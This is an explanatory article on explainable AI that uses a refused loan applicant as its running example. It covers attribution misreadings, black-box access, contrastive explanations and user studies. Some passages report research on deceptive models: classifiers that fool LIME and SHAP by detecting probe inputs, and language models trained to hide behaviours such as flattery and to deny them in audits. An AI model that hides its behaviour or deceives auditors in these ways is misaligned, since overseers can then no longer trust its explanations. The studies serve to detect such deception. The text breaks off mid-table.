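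Four of the nine also misread the attribution by taking a negative contribution as a reason to increase the feature. If a model penalizes both very few and very many credit accounts, for example, this misreading could lead someone with a dozen accounts to open another and lower their score further.

More information did not reliably help. When the researchers showed people all three explanations side by side, they tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations did not correct them either. One participant saw a global ranking of features after the local one and was confused that they differed.

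The researchers concluded that people need to hear why their inference fails before they receive a better explanation. Their Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that. If it can't, the chatbot says why and then shows one that can. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary programs calculate the explanations.

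The experiment had 316 participants, who saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. A third had only the explanation, a third had a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Participants in the chatbot groups asked at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that participants got right.

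| Condition | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy also rose on the questions that the attributions did settle, from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the Navigator, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. Practice is less likely to explain the Navigator's lead over the simpler chatbot, since those two groups spent almost the same amount of time.

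It is less clear how much the Navigator helps with the applicant's mistake in particular, because the published percentages combine all six unanswerable questions, and only two of those were about applicants in general. The other four were about things such as the effect of raising a feature, which an attribution does not show even for the person it describes.

A system of this kind also has to choose the second explanation well. Suppose the refused applicant asks whether €1,000 of debt always lowers the score by one point. The chatbot could correctly reply that the figure holds only for cases like theirs, and then show the partial dependence curve. The applicant would then tell the friend that €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.6 points. The friend would pay off €333 instead of €200, and the lender would refuse the loan again.

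## Model view: inputs and outputs, or the inner workings

The lender could help the friend avoid this second refusal in two ways. It could publish its formula, and the friend would see that at an income of €4,000, each €1,000 of debt lowers the score by only 0.2 points. This is a white-box view of the model, which includes its inner workings. The lender could also put a calculator online that runs the model, so the friend could type in lower and lower debts until the answer changed. This is a black-box view, which covers only inputs and outputs.

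### Three meanings of "black box"

Researchers use the same two terms for three different distinctions, which answer three different questions:

- Can people read the model itself? *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* calls a model explainable by design if the reasons for its decisions are directly accessible. Methods that explain any other model are post-hoc, meaning that they work after the fact.
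- Does the explanation method need the internals? A model-agnostic method such as LIME works on any model, because it only has to run it. A model-specific method works on one type of model, often by using its internals. Gradient methods, for example, use a neural network's weights to calculate how much a tiny change in each input would shift the output.
- Does the user see the internals?

The answers often differ for the same explanation.

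| Explanation | Readable model? | Method uses internals? | User sees internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's published formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lender's online calculator | Yes | No | No |
| LIME weights for a neural network | No | No | No |
| Gradient weights for a neural network | No | Yes | No |
| A diagram of the connections a neural network uses | No | Yes | Yes |

In the calculator example, the lender has a readable model, but its applicants can't see inside it. The same is true of a readable decision tree if its owner releases only its outputs. Gradient weights come from inside the network, but the user receives a list of numbers that looks just like one from LIME.

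### What each view can settle

Suppose the refused applicant tries three combinations in the calculator.

| Income | Debt | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.83 |

The applicant learns from the second answer that paying off €1,000 would be enough, which is what they most want to know. But the three answers together don't show that the rule changes at an income of 4. Someone who knows how the lender turns scores into chances can work out that the scores are 1, 2 and 3.6, and a single formula, s = 2.6I − D − 4.8, fits all three exactly. Under that formula, the friend, who earns 4 and owes 11, would have a score of −5.4 instead of the true 1.8, and would conclude that getting the loan meant paying off €7,400 instead of €1,000.

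A fourth query, with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, would expose the mistake, because the single formula predicts a chance of 0.93 but the calculator returns 0.86. The applicant could then find the income at which the rule changes, to within €10, in about seven more queries by repeatedly halving the range between 3 and 4. Even then, the lender could have another rule for incomes above 20, and no finite number of queries can exclude every such possibility.

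The formula excludes them at once. But the applicant has to read two cases and an exponential function, and reading all 100 trees of the intensive care model is hopeless. Probing a model supports claims about its behaviour on inputs someone has tried, while reading its internals supports claims about its mechanism and, through that, about inputs nobody has tried. Each view can also be used to check the other. For example, a few queries would show whether the lender uses the published formula.

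### Models that agree for different reasons

A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict almost equally well but may work differently. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Suppose all the lender's past applicants earned 3 or 5 and owed between 2 and 10. A rule that ignored debt and approved everyone with an income of at least 4 would have made the same decisions as the lender's model. But under this rule, the refused applicant could pay off the whole debt and still not get the loan.

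Dishonest companies can exploit this freedom. LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial variations, many of which don't resemble any real person. In 2019, Slack and colleagues built models that detect such variations. These models use race or gender to make decisions about real people, but use a harmless feature for the artificial cases. LIME or SHAP then identifies the harmless feature as the reason for the decision.

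Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use a test called AXE to catch this deception. It scores a set of feature attributions in four steps:

1. For each case, take the n features that the explanation ranks as most important.
2. Find the real cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's prediction for the case from its predictions for these neighbours.
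4. Count how often the guess is right across the dataset.

Because AXE uses only real cases, the model never gets an opportunity to switch to its harmless rule.

The researchers tested AXE on ten deceptive models, built from one dataset on credit and two on criminal justice. In all ten cases, the true explanations, which named race or gender, scored higher (0.955 to 1) than the false ones (0.68 to 0.77). Of two older measures based on how the output changes when the inputs are altered, one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

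The conditions favoured AXE. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, and each named a single feature. The models used only race or gender on real cases, so that feature alone was enough to recover almost every prediction. A model that gave race a small weight among many other features would be harder to detect.

AXE also only ranks explanations that someone has already proposed, and it can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely accompanies it. If everyone of one race in the data lived in the same district, race and district would score equally well. Separating them from the model's outputs would require queries about people who aren't in the data, but a deceptive model can give misleading outputs for those queries, so someone would have to examine its inner workings.

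### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The local surrogate s = I − D, for example, is wrong for higher earners.

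Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables whose features have a clear meaning. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts another arrest for defendants who are men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or anyone with more than three. She reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use. Rashomon sets strengthen her case, because if many different models predict equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is readable.

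Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that an explanation only has to be right where someone uses it. The refused applicant can use the formula s = I − D to work out exactly how much debt to pay off, and its errors above €4,000 do no harm as long as the applicant knows about the limit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pragmatic position, that explanations need only serve goals such as prediction and control.

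Another reply is that some tasks have no readable model that performs well. For example, no known short list of rules can recognize faces or write an essay.

For the lender, I and D are two columns in a table, and Rudin's argument seems right. Looking for a readable model takes the lender little effort, while the applicant bears the consequences of any error in the explanation. The pragmatic reply is stronger for image and language models, where the task can't be done without a black box.

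Another objection is that a model can be readable in principle without helping actual readers. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which people found a black-box model just as explainable as a linear regression and a decision tree, possibly because the readable models gave them too much information.

### What people learn from seeing inside

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) report the best-known experiment on this question in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They trained a model to sort applicants to a US graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The model was linear and therefore readable by design, so "black box" and "white box" referred only to what people saw.

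The white-box version had a bar chart showing how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision. The black-box version showed only the attributes and the decision. Each version had an interactive form, in which people could change the attributes, and a static form with fixed profiles. A control group saw only a list of attributes.

The 199 participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. Some questions used unnamed attributes, so that people couldn't answer by guessing that better grades help. The table gives the averages implied by the published regressions.

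| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people who saw the algorithm's internals answered about one more question correctly, and that people who could interact with it answered about two more. Both figures look slightly too high. The regression's baseline is 4.88, about the average for the control and static black-box groups combined, so the analysis seems to have counted the control group as black-box users. Without the control group, white-box users gave 0.6 to 0.8 more correct answers than black-box users, and users of the interactive versions gave 1.5 to 1.8 more than users of the static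 ones. Interaction still helped more, but people also spent longer on the interactive versions. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

Later studies support the finding on interaction more clearly than the one on internals. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. They found that interactivity had positive effects, but that explanations in general had mixed effects on users' understanding when tested. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), people without expertise learned more about a model's decisions from a dialogue than from a static explanation. Those who asked specific questions about individual attributes gained the most.

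In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people rated a transparent algorithm as easier to understand than Shapley explanations, the kind SHAP produces, but did better on comprehension tests with the Shapley explanations. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues on inner workings, but their "white-box" bar chart also breaks a decision down into contributions, much as a Shapley explanation does. Both experiments may therefore show that people learn from such a breakdown, whatever it is called.

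### Access to the internals of language models

A language model contains billions of weights, so nobody can read it the way they would read the lender's formula. Researchers have developed tools that extract something smaller from the weights and intermediate calculations. To test whether these tools help, researchers plant a secret in a model and see whether an investigator can discover it.

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 versions of a small language model, each trained on a hidden decision tree. Each tree used one to four of ten fields to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely and some not to explain it at all. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 others.

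| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No training to explain | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps paths through the network | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Internal access therefore helped most when the model's own explanation was missing or false, and only with gradient-based tools. Scores from those tools largely reflected whether a field affected the decision. Scores from several other tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

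Even the gain from relevance patching is modest. A simple program with no access to the internals took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten decisions, and it was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a tree.

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any internal tool can add for an ideal predictor:

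gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of known decisions, and V is the model's own explanation. The mutual information I is measured in nats. If W adds no information about Y beyond what D, V and X provide, the gain is zero, no matter how much of the network the tool has examined.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training in *Pando* had damaged the models' general abilities, and they retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate calculations into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens did poorly in *Pando* partly because of the test models, which is a reason for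 caution about the tools that failed there.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much larger language model and more realistic secrets. They trained 56 versions to have hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which used another AI to write many text openings for the model to continue.

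Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those with the most effective training against confession. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes failed to use a correct clue. For example, when one tool pointed to programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools.

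These experiments measure whether access improves predictions of behaviour, but not whether it reveals the mechanism, as the lender's formula does. Méloux and colleagues tested whether access reveals the mechanism, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that perform the whole task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers could see every weight but had no agreed criterion for choosing among some 45,000 explanations.

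Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found a similar problem when studying how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. He varied seven choices an analyst must make when searching for a circuit, using only settings from published software, and turned each result into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a statement, 41% placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and spread it over many components, while 28% placed it in a few components of the late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time.

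Among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits were not arbitrary. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and the figures may not carry over to current models. But a regulator given only one of these statements could not tell that another competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have identified the opposite end of the network.

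## Outcome comparison: why this result rather than another

Even if analysts agreed on how the lender's model works, someone would still have to decide which part of it to explain to the refused applicant. The choice depends on what the applicant is comparing the refusal with. Someone who expected an approval needs to know that the score is one point short, while someone whose colleague has the same debt and got the loan needs to know about the colleague's income.

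### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". People often leave the foil unsaid, which makes a "why" question ambiguous. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's example of this. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

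Lipton also proposed a test for a good answer, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, an answer must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of Q not happening. Miller illustrates this with a program that labels a photograph as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings support "crow", but they don't answer "Why a crow and not a magpie?", because a magpie has them too. A good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and leaves out everything the two birds share, so it is shorter.

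Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" simply means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. Lipton replied that this reading requires too much of an explanation. Someone who asks why a barn burned down would have to be told about the oxygen in the air and why barns don't normally burn, when they only wanted to know about the dropped cigarette.

Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish four forms of explanatory question. The lender's model gives a different answer to each.

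| Form | The refused applicant's version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did you refuse me? | An income of 3 and a debt of 2 give a score of 1, and approval takes 2 |
| Contrast between properties | Why a refusal rather than an approval? | The score is one point short |
| Contrast between objects | Why me, when you approved my colleague with the same debt? | The colleague earns 4, which adds a point and makes debt count for a fifth as much |
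| Contrast between times | Why now, when you approved me last year? | It depends on whether the applicant's figures or the model changed |

The applicant's own approval is hypothetical, but the colleague's really happened. Ylikoski calls such a real comparison case a surrogate, and Miller gives it a separate formal definition. The choice of surrogate can change the answer. The applicant lost the loan because of income when compared with this colleague, but because of debt when compared with another colleague, who earns 3 and owes 1.

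A plain-fact question may have no implied foil. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of the social sciences, Van Bouwel and Weber think people usually ask such questions out of curiosity and want an unbroken causal story, but ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Most people who ask about a refused loan probably do so because they are surprised.

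### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Both kinds of explanation mention something that did not happen, and papers often merge them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* separates them by whether the cause or the outcome is hypothetical. A counterfactual explanation describes what the outcome would have been if a cause had been different, while a contrastive explanation gives the reason a different outcome did not occur. "Your debt left you one point short of approval" is contrastive, and "With a debt of 1, you would have got the loan" is counterfactual. Turning one into the other is easy here but less natural in the crow example, where the white colouring answers the question without anyone having to imagine the bird in another colour.

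Papers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for a similar case with a different prediction, which most of the field calls a counterfactual explanation, to avoid confusion with the counterfactuals of statistical causality. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) uses "counterfactual" for contrastive questions with a hypothetical foil and "bi-factual" for those in which both events occurred.

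State and colleagues also give the standard recipe for finding a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues introduced in 2017. It looks for a new case x′ that keeps the following sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

f is the model, y′ is the output the user wants, x is the original case, d measures distance, and λ sets how strictly the new output must match y′. The first term pushes the case towards the desired outcome, and the second keeps it close to the original.

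The result depends on the distance measure d. If d counts the features that change, cutting the debt to 1 and raising the income to 4 tie at one change each. If d is straight-line distance, the best solution is to raise income and cut debt by €500 each. An income of 3.5 and a debt of 1.5 give a score of 2 at a distance of 0.71, compared with 1 for either single change. Neither measure reflects that earning an extra €1,000 every month is much harder than repaying €1,000 once.

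### What fixes an outcome, and what can change it

Researchers in formal explainability derive explanations by logical proof instead of sampling. They use two definitions, in which v is the case and c is its prediction.

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the outcome. Every case that agrees with v on those features also receives the prediction c.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the outcome. At least one case that agrees with v on all the other features receives a prediction other than c.

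"Minimal" means that no feature can be dropped from the set. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes an abductive explanation as an answer to "Why is the prediction k?" and a contrastive explanation as an answer to "How can the prediction be changed?"

Four cases are enough to work out both for the refused applicant.

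| | Debt of 1 | Debt of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3 | Approved | Refused |
| Income of 4 | Approved | Approved |

An income of 3 does not guarantee a refusal, because the application would be approved if the debt were 1. A debt of 2 does not guarantee it either, because the application would be approved if the income were 4. The only abductive explanation is therefore income and debt together. The two contrastive explanations are income alone and debt alone. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through an abstract example with the same structure.

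The two kinds are duals. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. An abductive explanation holds its features fixed, so if it shared none with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that contrastive explanation would be free to change, and they could change the prediction. Programs use the duality to compute one kind from the other. The duality also implies, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one.

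Abductive and contrastive explanations can differ from a feature attribution. An applicant who earns 1 and owes 2 would still be refused after paying off the whole debt, because that would raise the score only to 1. Income alone is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. But a feature attribution would report that debt lowers the score by 2, so the applicant might pay off the debt and still be refused.

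A formal contrastive explanation names features but not their new values. For the original applicant, "debt" is a correct explanation even though a debt of 3 would not lead to approval. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a stricter type that gives new values for some features, lists the old values that must stay, and guarantees a different prediction whatever values the other features take. In the table above, a debt of 1 qualifies because it leads to approval at either income. In their tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more feature changes than the counterfactuals produced by popular methods that return a single case.

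The formal definition also accepts any other prediction as the foil, despite its name. This makes no difference for a lender with two possible decisions, but for an image classifier with a thousand classes, a set of pixels would qualify if changing it changed the prediction from "husky" to "teapot". *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) points out that the definition is simple to adapt to one chosen class.

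Even with the right foil, the applicant does not know which feature matters more. Income and debt look equal as contrastive explanations, but an income of 4 raises the chance of repayment to 0.83, while a debt of 1 raises it to exactly 0.5, so a late fee of a few euros would bring another refusal. Like other local explanations, these two do not show how the lender treats debt at higher incomes.

These explanations also don't show whether a change is feasible. The applicant may have €1,000 in savings but can't simply decide to earn €1,000 more a month. State and colleagues' tool, REASONX, lets users add such facts as constraints. If the applicant specifies that income must stay at 3, only changes to the debt remain. This works well as long as someone knows the constraint and enters it.

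### "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap showing which pixels mattered to the prediction. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers often can't tell which question such a map answers. It classifies the questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dog. A map that highlights fur texture might explain why the model predicted husky rather than shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it predicted a dog rather than a cat.

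Many methods calculate a map from the model's score for one class. To make the map contrastive, Elisha and colleagues apply the same calculation to the difference between two classes' scores, f_A − f_B. For a group of classes, they add up the scores of its members.

They then propose four measures of whether a map is faithful to the model, one for each of four questions. The measure for two classes, called the Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS), is

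CCS = area under the curve of f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)

The map under test marks the pixels that favour class B over class A. In the experiments, A is the model's prediction and B is the next most probable class in the same group. A program blacks out the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step, x_α is the resulting image, and f_A and f_B are the model's probabilities for the two classes. If the marked pixels are the evidence for B, blacking them out should lower the probability of B more than that of A, so the gap between the two should be large.

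The measure has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Suppose the model gives husky a probability of 0.7 and shih-tzu 0.1. A map that marked only empty background would leave the gap at about 0.6 for many steps and score well without having found any evidence. The other three measures avoid this by counting only changes from the original image:

- "Why sports car and not other cars?" (CGC) combines the drop for the sports car with the average rise for the group.
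- "Why car?" (PGS) takes the average drop across the group.
- "Why car and not truck?" (CGS) combines the average drop for one group with the average rise for the other.

Elisha and colleagues tested five methods on each of two types of neural network. They count ten methods in all, although Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) was tested on both types. The table shows the scores for one network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The last column gives scores on CDROP, an older contrastive measure.

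| Method | Sports car, not convertible (CCS) | Sports car, not other cars (CGC) | Car (PGS) | Car, not truck (CGS) | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.4 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.5 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.6 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.9 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.5 | 7.54 |

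The ranking hardly depends on the question. Four networks, three image collections and four questions give 48 rankings, and the order changes in only one, where Score-CAM narrowly beats Grad-CAM on "Why car?" The ranking depends far more on the measure. On CDROP, IIA falls from first to third and SHAP drops below Integrated Gradients.

Elisha and colleagues take IIA's third place as a sign that CDROP is flawed, since IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. They may be right, but three of the paper's four authors also developed IIA, so its win on their new measures is weak evidence for those measures. They also conclude from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the four formulas average over different sets of classes, so their scores are not really comparable.

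The stable order also doesn't show that the question is unimportant, because every method produced a new map for each question and each map was scored on the question it was made for. The paper's main concern is that people receive a map for "Why husky?" when they wanted to know why not a shih-tzu. The experiment didn't test how much that mistake matters, which would require scoring the first map on the second question or showing both maps to people.

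### Whether people want a contrast

Early evidence came from automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three videos and classified 151 (90%) as contrastive. But 75 of those were in the category "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" Anyone can add "rather than not" to a "why" question, so this category doesn't show that participants had a foil in mind. Another 35 compared one action with another, which is better evidence.

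In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, 20 volunteers could propose a change to a plan and see the new plan that resulted. For half of them, the program also highlighted the differences and costs. Median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3.0 without it. Both groups saw the new plan, so the study tested whether the highlighting helps and did not compare contrastive explanations with other kinds. The published p-value, about one in ten million, also seems to have been calculated as if every rating came from a different person.

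A much larger study found no general preference for contrast. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed answers from 698 people in the United States, collected in 2022. Each person read one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six explanations of the AI's decision:

- a complete list of causes
- a counterfactual
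- a contrast with someone who got the opposite outcome
- a contrast with the person's own past, when the outcome was different
- two comparisons with a similar person who got the same outcome, one brief and one detailed

Overall, people ranked the complete list highest for trust, usefulness, understandability, level of detail and general preference, even though they found it easier to pick out the important information in four of the other five explanations. The complete list was less popular for the refused loan, where the favourites were the counterfactual (the applicant would have got the loan with a job and an income above $40,000) and the contrast with an approved customer. For a late arrival predicted by a driving app, the contrast with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete list.

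All three contrastive explanations were short and the complete one was long, so the rankings can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of length. The rankings also measure only what people liked, and the study did not test what they understood. In the written comments, 14 people disliked being compared with other people and 13 disliked comparisons of any kind, which suggests that some people object to certain comparisons on principle.

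Surprise seems to make contrastive explanations more valuable, as Van Bouwel and Weber's account would predict. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, wrote explanations that first state what one might have expected and then explain why the model predicted something else. People found these especially valuable when the prediction differed from what they had expected. In a second study, on the risk of heart disease, participants chose follow-up questions with one of three goals: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it. For all three, they most often chose to ask which changes would lead to a specific different prediction.

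Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared contrastive explanations with full ones and with no explanation. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff's method starts with all the reasons for an action and removes those that apply equally to the foil, the alternative being asked about. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts remain, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

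In 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the contrastive explanations stayed short, and their median length was roughly constant once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

Winikoff then showed people three scenarios with a robot that makes pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Removing careless or inconsistent responses left 104 of the original 161. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and 0.042). Ratings of explanation quality did not differ significantly, and contrastive explanations improved self-rated understanding in only one of the six scenarios.

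Surprisingly, median trust was higher in the group without explanations than in the group with full explanations, though the difference was not significant. In two scenarios, people without an explanation were significantly more confident than people who had read a full one that the system had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust.

Higher trust was appropriate here, because the robot and the drone acted sensibly every time. The study therefore can't show whether a contrastive explanation would also make people trust a bad decision. Short explanations leave out reasons, and an omitted reason might reveal a mistake.

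### When the system guesses the wrong foil

Winikoff also asked everyone which of the two explanations they preferred in each scenario. People preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. The foils probably explain part of this pattern.

In the third scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula once the first side is ready. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air. But a person who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which the method had filtered out. Winikoff considers this mismatch a plausible reason for the result.

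The fourth scenario looks like a similar case, although Winikoff does not discuss it. A drone that has agreed to guide a rescuer flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation was that the drone was flying there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. Most people would surely have wondered why it was not guiding the rescuer. The full explanation answered that first, by stating that the battery was low.

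Winikoff mainly advises letting the user name the foil, the alternative result to compare against. If the user doesn't, Winikoff's method works out the explanation for every possible foil and combines them, keeping each reason relevant to at least one. The combined explanation is less likely to miss what the user wanted to know, but it can be longer.

Another option is to estimate what the user expected. Maruf and colleagues do this with statistics from the training data. In their example, a model assigns a child a priority place at a nursery, although only 11% of children with good existing childcare get one and 54% go on a waiting list. The explanation states that one might expect the waiting list, but that among children in average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get a priority place. Maruf and colleagues stress that these expectations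 are plausible, but that a given user may not have them.

If the lender used statistics to choose the foil for the refused applicant, it would probably choose an approval and reply that the debt is €1,000 too high. This would confuse an applicant who wanted to know why a colleague with the same debt got the loan. The reply implies that the colleague owes less, which the applicant knows is false, so the applicant would naturally conclude that the lender unfairly favoured the colleague. In fact, the colleague got the loan because they earn €1,000 more a month.

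## Explanation structure: weights, rules, examples, concepts and text

Once the lender knows the applicant is asking about the colleague, it must still choose a form for the answer. It could send two columns of numbers, a rule about incomes of €4,000 or more, the colleague's figures (if privacy law allows) or a sentence. Evidence comparing these forms is lopsided because most studies test only one of them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 58 user studies that showed people the importance of each feature, but only 14 with examples, 10 with rules and 8 with counterfactuals.

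### Five forms

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguish five types.

| Form | What a program produces | What the user sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input feature | A bar chart, a heatmap or highlighted words | Which inputs counted, and how much? |
| Concept explanation | A measure of how far a human idea, such as "striped", figures in the model's intermediate calculations | A short list of named concepts | Which recognizable properties mattered? |
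| Example explanation | Real or invented cases that are similar, typical or minimally different | One or more complete cases | Which cases does the model treat alike, and which differently? |
| White-box surrogate | A readable model that imitates the complex one | A decision tree, a set of rules or a formula | What pattern do the decisions follow? |
| Natural-language explanation | Text that the model writes with its prediction, or that a language model writes afterwards | One or more sentences | Why, in ordinary words? |

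The types overlap. LIME, for instance, fits a surrogate model and reports the surrogate's coefficients as a feature attribution. Counterfactuals count as examples because the user receives a complete alternative case. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude text from natural-language explanations if it only puts another explanation into words. "Your income added 3 points and your debt took away 2" is therefore still a feature attribution, and they recommend evaluating the numbers behind it.

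Concepts would add little for this lender, because the applicant already understands income and debt. Concepts would help more with a model that uses thousands of bank transactions, because "irregular income" is easier to understand than a weight for every payment.

### One refusal in four forms

The refused applicant earns 3 and owes 2. All four of these explanations could be true at once.

| Form | What the lender sends | What the applicant still doesn't know |
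|---|---|---|
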